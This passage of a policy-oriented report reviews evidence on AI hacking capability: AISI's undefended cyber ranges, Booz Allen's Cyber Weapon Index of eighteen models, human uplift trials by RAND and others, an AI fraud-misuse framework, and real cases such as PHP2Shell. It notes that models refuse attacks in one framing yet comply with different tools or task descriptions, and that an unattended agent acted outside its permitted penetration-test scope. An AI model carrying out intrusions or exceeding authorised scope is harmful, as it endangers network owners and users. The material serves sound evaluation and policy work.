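All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs were on the same network, Zero Energy, with the same set-up error. The interval of 74–100% is therefore an estimate of how reliably the model breaks into that network. To estimate how often it would break into hardened networks in general, AISI would have to test it on many of them rather than repeat the test on one.

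### The missing defenders

The main objection to all these results is that nobody was defending the networks. In April, AISI acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that it didn't penalize models for doing things that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

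Defenders make a long attack harder to complete. Suppose each of 32 steps carries a 5% chance of raising an alarm that leads someone to shut the intruder out. The intruder then has a 19% chance of reaching the end unnoticed, the same as the earlier model's chance of reaching the end with one try at each step. On an undefended range, a model can improve its chances by trying again, but on a defended one each extra try could also get it caught.

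Zero Energy only partly meets the objection, because it had automated security controls but no security team watching for and responding to alarms. The result therefore provides no evidence on whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage on a live network. Thesis9 quotes AISI calling the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' skill, since they might do more with larger budgets or better harnesses, but their success rate against a defended company could still be lower.

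However, speed would help an attacker. At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs could fit between a security team leaving at 5 p.m. and returning at 9 a.m. the next day. A company with nobody on call overnight would be in much the same position as Zero Energy if its automatic controls didn't stop the attack.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated company networks, does include some with defences. In its tests of working through a network, GPT-5.5 scored about 32% on a measure based on three attempts, and 46% when the testers gave it more concrete hints. These percentages are averages, so they don't isolate the effect of the defences. In one defended network with three segments, GPT-5.5 moved from segment to segment but didn't complete the final part of the attack. The researchers concluded that compromising a whole network and staying hidden remained difficult for the agents they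 tested. However, GPT-5.5 is older than the models that beat Zero Energy.

Some of Irregular's scenarios also have monitoring software that reacts to an intruder. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on that set, but it is unclear from this average how much of the difficulty came from the monitoring.

Testers can learn something about how stealthy a model is without adding a defender, by recording the alarms it would have set off. In *The Offensive Frontier*, the American consultancy Booz Allen reports that it scores models on its own test network partly from intrusion detection records. A count of alarms wouldn't show how a model would behave once someone started shutting it out, but it would distinguish an attack that succeeded quietly from one that a competent team would have stopped in the first hour.

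RAND recommends that tests of AI hacking include active defenders. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in July that testers were still a long way from knowing whether a model could cause harm on a real system. His company sells attack testing by AI agents, so it benefits if people think existing tests are inadequate. Zero Energy has since made the tests more realistic, but they still don't include a security team, so his criticism still applies on that point.

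### Ranges that models outgrow

AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to be useful for comparing the best models. By July, the strongest closed models were finishing The Last Ones in six or seven out of ten attempts. Models solved the Zero Energy range the first time AISI used it. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

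Part of the problem is that models improve while a range is being built. If the length of task they can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it slightly more than doubles during five months of construction. If it doubles every 2.9 months, as AISI's larger token budgets imply, it more than triples. A designer who aims just beyond the best current model will probably finish with a range that the next model can solve. These rates come from short tasks and may not apply exactly to networks, but they suggest how far ahead the designer has to aim.

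GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, so only their times and costs show which is better at it. To learn more from the range, AISI plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. This would correct for the set-up error, and models might again fail some runs.

Adding defenders would make the test harder and more realistic, but also less repeatable. A human security team would have to monitor about 185 hours of activity to cover twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time, and would learn the model's habits along the way. Defensive software would behave more consistently and could monitor every run at once. But a model might beat it every time by exploiting a single blind spot, and the score would then exaggerate the model's ability to evade other defences.

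A range that has become too easy for the best models can still be useful for testing weaker ones. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, so the range distinguishes the models of July from those of the autumn. AISI plans to test other developers' models on it. Testing each new open-weight model on it as well would clearly show governments when anyone with suitable hardware can download a model with this level of skill.

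## Booz Allen's ranking of eighteen models

The American consultancy Booz Allen published the Cyber Weapon Index on 2 September 2026 in *The Offensive Frontier*. The index puts many models through the same tests and ranks them, whereas AISI usually publishes results for one or two new models at a time. The first edition covers nine American and nine Chinese models, and it is the fullest public study of AI hacking by a large government contractor.

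The index appears to be Booz Allen's own project. The firm builds technology for American defence and civilian agencies, but it names no government client for the study and presents the index as its own benchmark, so it presumably decided what to test and publish. Booz Allen had already done similar research in *What's in America's Code?* (2026), which compares four Chinese models with one American model, partly to find out whether the Chinese ones write less secure code. Because the ranking is public, outsiders can at least check the arithmetic, which they can't do with the work DSIT bought.

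### Two scores and their average

The Vulnerability Research Score measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled software, which is made up of processor instructions and lacks the names and comments that help people read source code. Booz Allen gave the models two programs. One was a small program with a flaw the firm had planted. The other was a large software library in real use, with a genuine flaw.

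The Kill Chain Attainment Score measures how far a model gets through an attack on a company network. Booz Allen divides the attack chain, or "kill chain", into seven stages: scouting, getting in, establishing a foothold, obtaining credentials, gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines, and taking control of the whole network. The network runs Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and permissions, so an intruder who controls Active Directory controls nearly everything connected to it. The models attacked the network both with and without a stolen employee login.

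Each model controlled its own attacking machine and issued one command at a time. Booz Allen measured each model's progress using the network's traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors, as well as the transcript. This is a strength of the design because a model may report a success it hasn't had. Scoring by general stages also lets the firm compare models that take different routes, which is difficult on Zero Energy.

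The index is the average of the two scores:

CWI = (VRS + KCAS) / 2

Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 74 for vulnerability research and 86 for the attack, so its index is (74 + 86) / 2 = 80.

### How far the models got

| Rank | Model | Country | Vulnerability research | Attack chain | Furthest stage | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos | US | 74 | 86 | Full control | 80 |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 | US | 43 | 55 | Full control | 49 |
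| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 39 | 53 | Other machines | 46 |
| 4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | US | 20 | 56 | Full control | 38 |
| 5 | Kimi K3 | China | 38 | 38 | Other machines | 38 |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 | China | 27 | 47 | Full control | 37 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 22 | 50 | Credentials | 36 |
| 8 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | US | 23 | 45 | Other machines | 34 |
| 9 | Nemotron-Ultra | US | 29 | 36 | Foothold | 33 |
| 10 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 13 | 34 | Other machines | 23 |
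| 11 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | China | 0 | 34 | Getting in | 17 |
| 12 | Qwen3.5-397B | China | 0 | 34 | Credentials | 17 |
| 13 | MiniMax-M3 | China | 0 | 31 | Getting in | 15 |
| 14 | Nemotron-Super | US | 0 | 31 | Getting in | 15 |
| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | US | 0 | 27 | Getting in | 13 |
| 16 | GLM-4.5-Air | China | 0 | 22 | Getting in | 11 |
| 17 | Qwen3.6-35B | China | 0 | 19 | Getting in | 9 |
| 18 | Qwen3-Coder | China | 0 | 9 | None listed | 4 |

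(Some averages look half a point out, presumably because of rounding.)

All the models except Qwen3-Coder got into the network. Booz Allen reports that only Mythos can carry out the whole attack, yet its table lists four models as reaching the final objective. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, found this confusing and concluded from another of the firm's charts that full marks require a model to take control reliably. With a stolen login, Mythos took control on every attempt. According to Booz Allen, it was also the only model to pass the test without one.

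The attack score depends on more than the furthest stage a model reaches. Three models scored 34, although one of them moved to other machines and another never got past the first entry point. The score presumably combines repeated attempts under both conditions, but Booz Allen doesn't publish the points for each stage.

The results for vulnerability research are harder to follow. Booz Allen says that models of every kind scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, but nine frontier models all scored zero on the genuine one. In the same paragraph, it says that Anthropic's frontier models identified the genuine flaw and that Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* suggests that the zeros reflect how the test was scored rather than what happened in every attempt.

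That reading doesn't explain the table. Eight models have a vulnerability score of zero, which is odd if most models did well on the planted flaw and it counts towards the score. Grok-4.5 scored almost twice as high as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, apparently without identifying the genuine flaw. Separate scores for the two programs would probably clear this up.

The American models average 38 on the index and the Chinese ones 19, although Booz Allen says it found "no substantial differentiation between U.S. and Chinese models". Part of the gap in averages may come from the firm's choice of models, since the Chinese list includes several lightweight versions. Even so, the best Chinese model scored less than half as much as Mythos.

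At least one result agrees with earlier evidence. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at finding flaws by 38 to 27, and had also beaten it in the British and American institutes' July test of exploiting known flaws.

### The addendum and the October update

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within days of the first ranking (Patience, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*). Booz Allen updated the ranking on 9 September. The new edition of the report keeps the original text and includes an addendum, which Booz Allen says supersedes the original rankings "where noted".

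For a week, until the addendum, Mythos was the only model with full marks. Sanabria reads the new charts as showing that Mythos and GPT-6 Astra reliably take control of the network and that three others, including the open-weight model GLM-5.2, do so occasionally.

By 28 October the index covered 30 models. Booz Allen (2026) ranks Claude Opus 5 first and says three models have reached what it calls the autonomous frontier. The highest attack score for a Chinese model had risen from 47 to 70, scored by GLM-5.3-Flash, which people can run on their own computers.

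Refusals also complicate the October ranking. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks because Booz Allen didn't have the special access that their developers require. The firm marks such models with an asterisk. A low attack score for one of them is evidence about its safeguards but only weak evidence about its skill.

In September Booz Allen predicted that most models would be able to complete the whole attack within six months. The firm presumably meant developers' next models, since a model doesn't improve by itself after its release. Three of the 30 models in the table can complete the attack, but that share is a poor test of the prediction because the table still includes older models. The prediction would have been easier to check if Booz Allen had named the developers it had in mind.

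Booz Allen has also tested AI agents on industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one case they got from the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

### The effect of an agent harness

For the ranking, Booz Allen gave the models almost no agent harness, so that the scores would reflect the models and not the software around them. It also paired a Claude Sonnet model with a harness built for attacks and found that the combination "rivaled" Mythos. The Next Web identifies the model as Sonnet 5, which ranked fifteenth with an index of 13, and says the harness closed a gap of 67 points.

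The published evidence doesn't support such an exact figure. Booz Allen doesn't report a score for the combination or the number of attempts. It also doesn't say whether Sonnet matched Mythos at finding flaws or only at attacking the network. If the harness raised Sonnet 5's attack score from 27 to 86 but left its vulnerability score at zero, its index would be 43, which would put it fourth, well behind Mythos.

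Some of the improvement could also come from fewer refusals. Booz Allen notes that a model may refuse an attack in one setting and carry it out in another, with different tools or a different description of the task. It also saw a general OpenAI model refuse a task that required stealth, while the version tuned for security work did it.

Still, even a rise from fifteenth place to fourth would be a serious problem for the ranking. Attackers choose their harness as well as their model, so a government that worried only about the top three models would be misjudging the risk. Booz Allen couldn't fix the ranking by adding the same number of points to every score. A model that keeps losing track of its work may gain a lot from a harness that keeps track for it, while a model that can't interpret what it has found may gain very little.

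Booz Allen hasn't tested Chinese or open-weight models with optimised harnesses, although it says its results "strongly suggest" that fully capable combinations exist. These would be among the most useful to test, because developers can't recall open-weight models. BushidoToken (2026), in *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools*, reports that newer and smaller ransomware groups are already trying out attack agents, but the leading gangs are "conspicuously absent" from the trend.

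Testing models without a harness is cheaper and prevents a developer from climbing the ranking by improving its software but not its model. But the models still need something to pass their commands to the attacking machine, and issuing one command at a time may suit some of them better than others. Testing each model with several harnesses and publishing its best result would be more informative. With five harnesses, the eighteen models would require 90 combinations, each needing repeated attempts.

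In its press release, Booz Allen (2026) rightly concludes, "The model is no longer the unit of risk. The system is." But the October edition still ranks models without a harness.

### Weighting, repetition and human baselines

Finding a flaw in a library and taking over a network are different skills, and Booz Allen gives no reason for weighting them equally. The weighting hardly affects the top three, because Mythos leads on both scores and Grok-4.5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol on both.

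Lower in the ranking, the order depends on how the index weights its two scores. Muse Spark 1.1 came second in the attack and ninth in vulnerability research, while Kimi K3 came eighth in the attack and fourth in vulnerability research. They tie at 38 only because the two scores count equally. If the attack counted for two-thirds of the index, Muse Spark would score 44 and stay fourth, and Kimi K3 would fall to seventh. If vulnerability research counted for two-thirds, Kimi K3 would be fourth and Muse Spark sixth.

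The right weighting depends on the attacker. Sanabria argues that opportunistic criminals don't need zero-days because years-old flaws still work. The attack score matters more for these criminals. A state trying to get into a well-maintained network might care more about vulnerability research.

The attack score also seems to have a ceiling below 100. Claude Opus 5 took full control on every attempt under both conditions, yet no American model has scored above 86. Six-sevenths is about 86%, so the best models may be skipping one of the seven stages and losing the points for it. If so, they have almost no room left to improve on half of the index. Axios cites a warning from Stanford University that some tests designed to last for years now become too easy for models within months.

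Booz Allen repeated each test but doesn't say how many times. If Mythos's perfect record with a stolen login came from two attempts, the lower limit on its true success rate would be 16%, using the same 95% intervals as for AISI's ranges. With ten attempts, it would be 69%. The missing number matters even more in the middle of the table, where the models in fourth to seventh place are within two points of each other. Without the number of attempts or a margin of error, nobody can tell whether a second round of testing would produce the same order.

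The index also has no human baseline, so readers can't tell whether a professional would need an afternoon or a fortnight to take over this network. A score of 50 would mean something quite different in each case. AISI at least estimated how long The Last Ones would take an expert.

Sanabria's main complaint is that the report omits costs. He suspects that even a five-figure sum per attack might deter criminals. The criticism is fair, but AISI's later results suggest that attacks are unlikely to cost that much, at least with the newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for breaking into Zero Energy was $168.

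### What "production-grade" means

Booz Allen calls its test network "production-grade" but elsewhere describes it as a controlled environment, so the term presumably means that the network resembles one that an organisation depends on for its daily work. Booz Allen doesn't give the number of machines, explain how the network's weaknesses got there, or say whether the network simulated employees at work. About two-thirds of the models reliably got in without a login, so at least one way in was probably easy to find.

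The report also calls the network "defended". The network had intrusion sensors, and Booz Allen used their records for scoring, but the report doesn't mention any person or program that tried to stop the models. Sanabria assumes there were no security controls or active defenders. If he is right, a model could set off every alarm and still get full marks. He does defend the choice of a Microsoft network, because most companies that attackers break into have simple networks of that kind.

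### The product launched on the same day

Booz Allen announced the index in the same press release as Vellox Labs Guile, a new product meant to disrupt attacks by AI agents by shaping what the agents see and trust. The firm therefore has an interest in results that make AI attackers look dangerous. It also has a partnership with OpenAI, one of the developers it ranks (Lyons-Burt, 2026, *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI*).

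Booz Allen defends its method by pointing out that it tested all the models under identical conditions and scored them from the logs, not from the models' own accounts. It describes the results as "independently verified", by which it means verified independently of the models. Booz Allen ran and scored the tests itself.

Most of the models failed to take over the network, and most did badly on the genuine flaw, which does not help anyone trying to exaggerate the danger. AISI's results on Zero Energy also support the firm's claim that the best models can complete an attack alone.

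For the defensive product, Booz Allen says that coordinated "Counter AI" measures reduced attackers' success by more than 95% in its tests, but The Next Web notes that nobody has verified this figure independently. The firm doesn't give the success rates before and after, the number of attempts or the models it used. If an agent normally succeeded in 60% of attempts, a 95% reduction would lower that to 3%. An attacker who could make 50 independent attempts without being stopped would still have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

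## Experiments with human participants

An uplift trial scores people, some of whom have a model to help them, whereas Booz Allen and AISI both scored models that worked alone.

### How an uplift trial works

The researchers recruit people, record how skilled they are, and assign them at random to work with or without AI. Both groups attempt the same tasks under the same time limit. The simplest measure of uplift is the AI group's success rate minus the control group's. If 45% succeed with AI and 30% without, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

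Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. In one hacking contest run by Hack The Box, 73% of the 120 teams with AI agents finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The teams chose whether to use AI, so some of that gap may be due to other differences between them. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark used agents, and that the teams most in need of help mostly didn't use them.

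The control group should also have the help that people could get without the model. Meta, the developer of the Llama models, let its control group use search engines. Meta's paper *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) reports no statistically significant increase in completed attacks among people who used Llama 3 405B.

Researchers also have to choose between counting finished attacks, which matter most to a victim, and counting steps, which gives them more data. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) counted steps. In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, with either AI-written code or only the internet. The novices with code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 1.71. In a second analysis, which compared the groups task by task, a random novice with code had an estimated 59% chance of beating one without. The interval was 46% to 72%,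 which includes the 50% that would mean no effect. With so few people and tasks, the conclusion depends on the choice of analysis.

### RAND's trial

AISI commissioned the largest of these trials from RAND, though none of the eight contracts on the British list matches it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. AISI wanted to know about attackers below expert level, so the participants were novices and more technical people, some with a background in security.

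Each participant had eight hours for the challenges, which covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and included three complete attack chains. The AI group used leading models available in August 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models served as chatbots, so participants had to carry out the advice themselves.

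Almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. AI's estimated effect on finishing a whole chain was generally not statistically significant.

For novices, the uplift was strongest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. This could matter more outside the laboratory, where novices who make no early progress can give up.

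Half of the AI group had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much public models help with their safeguards on. An attacker using a model without safeguards would have lost less time to refusals, although that model might also have been weaker.

### Why an insignificant result is not a zero

A difference is statistically significant, by the usual convention, if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A difference that is not significant may mean that AI has no effect, or that the trial was too small to detect one.

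The novices' 18 points show the problem. Suppose that half of the participants were novices, so that there were about 39 in each group, and that 12 finished the easiest chain without AI and 19 with it. The completion rates would be 31% and 49%. The approximate 95% interval for the uplift is

(p1 − p0) ± 1.96 × √[p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p0(1 − p0)/n0]

where p1 and p0 are the completion rates with and without AI, and n1 and n0 are the sizes of the two groups. With these invented counts, the interval runs from −3 to +39 points. The result would be compatible with no uplift at all, and also with AI more than doubling the number of novices who finish.

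With the same baseline, RAND would have needed about 110 novices per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of 18 points, and about 1,400 per group for a true uplift of 5 points. The apparent difference between novices and technical participants is even weaker evidence, because it is the gap between two uncertain estimates.

The harder chains are more informative. If all of the roughly 78 people with AI attempted one, an uplift of 20 percentage points would have meant about 16 extra successes. Almost nobody succeeded, so the chatbots of 2025 probably didn't do much to help people at this level finish a difficult attack.

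Aguirre and colleagues also found that, among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant either, and random assignment doesn't fully remove bias from them because they exclude people who didn't finish. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish slowly, their times would count towards the AI group's average, while similar novices in the control group would not finish and would be left out.

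### From adviser to operator

In June 2026 RAND published results from testing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same challenges, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it plain instructions with no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only to deal with hung processes.

RAND had changed two things since the first result, so this one doesn't simply reverse it. The models were newer, and the AI now did the hacking instead of advising a person. RAND reported no new group of human participants, so its results can't separate the two effects or show how well novices would do with the agent. RAND concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible, given how little the researchers contributed, but they knew that the challenges had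 solutions and could tell when a process was stuck. A novice might have given up or believed a false report of success.

The original control group is still useful because people without AI have probably not become much better at hacking since the first trial. Almost no one in that group finished the harder chains, so if nearly all novices could get the agent to perform as well as it did for RAND, the uplift on those chains would be close to 100 percentage points. The share of novices who could do so is unknown. The first trial's finding about the chatbots of 2025 is still valid, but by the time RAND published it, it was no longer a good guide to what novices could do with AI.

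In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system and report its weaknesses. They paired participants mainly by experience, then randomly chose one member of each pair to use the coding agent Claude Code with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The others could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours on a copy of the same network. The researchers also had the agent attempt the test alone.

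| Result | People with the agent | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, weighted by severity | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reported a finding inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If the agent made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in 2,500 trials. Yu and colleagues got a clear answer from a quarter as many people as RAND because the effect was large, the pairing removed some of the differences in skill, and a points score records more than a pass or fail. The highest individual score, though, came from someone working without AI, so access to it didn't outweigh every difference in skill.

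The agent alone beat the average of both human groups but didn't get into any internal machine. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and the agent together went further than either could alone. They may be right, but the comparison seems to rest on one unattended run. If the agent alone had the same 65% chance of getting inside as people using it, it would still fail about one run in three.

People with the agent also took 505 actions against machines or networks they had no permission to test, compared with 8 in the other group. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505. Staying within the permitted scope would matter to a company that hires testers but not to a criminal.

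### AISI's fraud and cybercrime framework

AISI has also tried to measure how much AI helps with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives, this time without human participants. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) worked with police and policy experts to divide each crime into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims. They wrote an opening request and a follow-up for each stage, and gave a model all twelve in order. They varied the supposed criminal's skill and whether the requests stated a criminal purpose.

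The researchers ran 1,674 of these twelve-question sequences (20,088 questions) on 14 models and repeated each sequence for a total of five runs. A language model graded the answers on two six-point scales that the experts had helped to write. "Actionability" measured whether the criminal could use the answer directly, and "information access" measured whether the answer gave more than an ordinary web search would.

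On actionability, 88.5% of answers scored one or two, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. On information access, 67.5% scored that low. Only 5.6% of answers contained material that was ready to use or better. The rate was 22.5% for two "uncensored" models, which other people had retrained to remove their safeguards. Models generally gave more help when requests didn't state a criminal purpose, but most of their answers were still of little practical use.

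AISI's summary of the study, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, attributes the strongest answers almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. But even if the uncensored models had supplied a seventh of all answers, with 22.5% of those ready to use, they would account for only a little over half of the ready-to-use material. Mistral Medium, which was not one of the uncensored models, had the highest predicted score for information access when requests sounded innocent.

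The margins of error are tiny (0.2 percentage points either way for the 88.5%) because there were so many answers, but they don't include the uncertainty about whether the scales measure help to a criminal. Nobody attempted the same tasks with a search engine, so the comparison with the web rests on expert judgement, as Mai and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested only text, although much of the reported fraud involving AI uses fake images or video. Their results are good evidence of what these models would write, but it would take an uplift trial to find out whether the writing helps anyone commit fraud.

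### What the trials leave out

These experiments measure how much AI helps attackers but not how much it helps defenders. A trial with passive targets would show an uplift even if defenders' own use of AI led to fewer successful attacks than before. A fuller experiment would also vary whether the defenders have AI. RAND warns that tests with active defenders would cost much more and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

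The participants also have permission to attack, so they don't risk prison. A real attacker who uses a company's chatbot may leave a record of every request, and one who follows bad advice may set off an alarm. These risks could deter people whom a trial would count as capable. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that assessors must also study whether attackers adopt AI and how much damage they could do with it. A trial can also understate the risk, since real attackers can take longer than eight hours, work in groups and choose an easier target.

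Human trials are also slow. RAND published its first study more than nine months after the release of GPT-5, one of the newest models tested. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete alone doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have roughly quadrupled between GPT-5's release and the study's publication.

Researchers could save time by keeping the tasks and the control group's results, and recruiting only a new AI-assisted group for each generation of models. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners, and the solutions it records include standard task libraries and evaluation software with tracked versions. However, reusing old control results would weaken the random assignment, because people recruited this year may differ from those recruited last year.

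A realistic control group is also becoming harder to find. In an online survey by Yu and colleagues, whose respondents may not be typical, 159 of 167 people with experience of penetration testing had used language models for it in the previous year. A tester who has relied on a coding agent for a year may do worse without it than someone who never had one. If a trial took the agent away from such testers to form a control group, their loss of practice would be measured as uplift.

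## Evidence from real software and real attacks

In the uplift trials, participants attacked systems that researchers had built or copied for them. Governments also have evidence from software that people use and from investigations of real break-ins. The evidence from software is easier to interpret because the people who searched it for flaws know what they did, while investigators of a break-in have to work out what happened from whatever traces the attacker left.

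### The British government's search of its own code

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons in 2026, where teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to look for flaws in public sector code. The centre is a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, and specialists from AISI and the NCSC worked with the teams. The teams searched only code that departments had already published. Attackers could read this code too, and sending it to an AI company needed little extra review.

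The teams reported 407 findings. The worst would have let outsiders get past a login, see private data or run their own code on a government system. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding.

That price somewhat understates the full cost because it leaves out the staff who had to check what the models produced. Departments also already knew about some of the 407 findings and had other protections in place. The centre doesn't say how many were both new and exploitable. If one in ten were, each would have cost about £320 in tokens, which is still less than a day of most consultants' time. The centre also doesn't say how much code the teams searched, so it's unclear whether 407 weaknesses is a high or low number.

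The teams chose their own methods. One passed each collection of code through six AI stages, each of which challenged the previous stage's work, and a person then checked the results. Another ran conventional scanning software first and gave its output to the models as leads. The centre concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how a team used it. It cites AISI's research in support but doesn't report testing the different methods on the same code.

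*AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes a comparison published by Anthropic, in which AI agents searched 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Agents working separately found 21, and agents that shared information found 266. The second group used about four times as many tokens, but the extra tokens probably explain only part of the difference.

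Checking the models' findings was the slow part of the British teams' work. Unlike the designer of a capture-the-flag task, the teams didn't know the answers in advance, and the models produced possible flaws far faster than people could confirm them. Each confirmed flaw then joined the queue for repair. The centre plans a second phase that will include unpublished code, which may well be worse because departments scrutinise code before they publish it.

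### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge partly avoided the problem of not knowing which flaws the software contained, because the organisers had planted flaws themselves. Competitors built systems to find the flaws, prove they were real and repair them automatically. It was also an unusual way for a government to buy help from security firms, because the results were public.

Trail of Bits, which had assessed models for the British Taskforce, came second in the final in August 2025. *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*, an article from NYU Tandon, the engineering school where one of the firm's founders studied, gives figures for one round of 48 challenges across 23 collections of code. The firm's system, Buttercup, found 28 vulnerabilities and successfully applied 19 patches. It also triggered a flaw that the organisers hadn't planted.

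Trail of Bits won $3 million for second place. It had already received $1 million to enter and $2 million as a finalist, so DARPA paid it $6 million in total, more than DSIT committed to its seven smaller cyber contracts combined. In return, DARPA got published scores and, because the competitors released their systems as open source, software that anyone can use. A contest is still easier than real maintenance work, because a patch that passes the organisers' checks might break something they didn't check, and the software's maintainers would want to read it before accepting it.

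Trail of Bits had expected much less from language models. Trail of Bits (2024) describes the firm's tests for the Taskforce in autumn 2023 in more detail than the British government did. The models matched experts, or helped novices a lot, only at tasks that were essentially writing, such as phishing emails. At finding flaws in source code and creating exploits, they performed like novices and helped novices only marginally. The firm therefore planned for its contest entry to avoid using language models to identify new kinds of flaw.

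Buttercup made more than 100,000 requests to language models, though it isn't clear how many of them were for finding flaws. The 2023 finding was probably right about the models of 2023, but a minister who kept relying on it would have been badly misinformed within two years.

### The race to repair PHP

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if they fix it before attackers use it. The best-known example is PHP, a programming language used by some 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its security team released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could have let an attacker without a login take control of a server.

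The two PHP flaws were more than a decade old. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, admits that it found one of the two flaws that year and then stalled for months (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). Earlier in 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used AI to help them develop working exploits.

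In *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did. That gives the AI too much credit, since at least one of the flaws was already on record. AI did help to change the judgement that the bugs were harmless. A maintainer who leaves a bug alone because it looks too hard to exploit is assuming that attackers lack the skill, and other software probably contains many old bugs left unfixed for the same reason.

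A repair also creates a danger, because anyone can compare the old and new versions and see what changed. Maintainers therefore try to keep a serious flaw secret until everyone can install the repair at once. In this case, Chainguard, a software supplier, shipped fixes before the agreed date, and its chief executive said that reports of attacks justified doing so. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't withstand scrutiny. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the official repairs, and reports mass activity soon after them.

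Many operators took their websites offline on 21 October. Popular AI (2026) points out in *PHP2Shell* that this was a precaution and doesn't show that anyone had hacked the sites. In the second week, Sanabria knew of attacks on decoy servers, which researchers set up to attract intruders, but of no breach caused by the flaws. As far as he could tell, none of the public exploits worked. Calif and Trail of Bits reportedly had working exploits and kept them private.

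By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The week without damage doesn't settle the question, because either quick repairs or a flaw that is hard to exploit would explain it. Servers whose owners didn't install the repair provide better evidence. Arghire reports that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. These would be compromised first if criminals had a reliable exploit. The research Sanabria cites suggests that public exploits are a poor indicator of what criminals have, so the failure of the public ones is only mildly reassuring.

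The NCSC's chief technology officer had already told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI uncovers old flaws, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. PHP was in some ways an easy case, since there were only two main flaws and both were widely publicised. Even organisations that can handle one such week may be unable to keep up if there are ten in a row.

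### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

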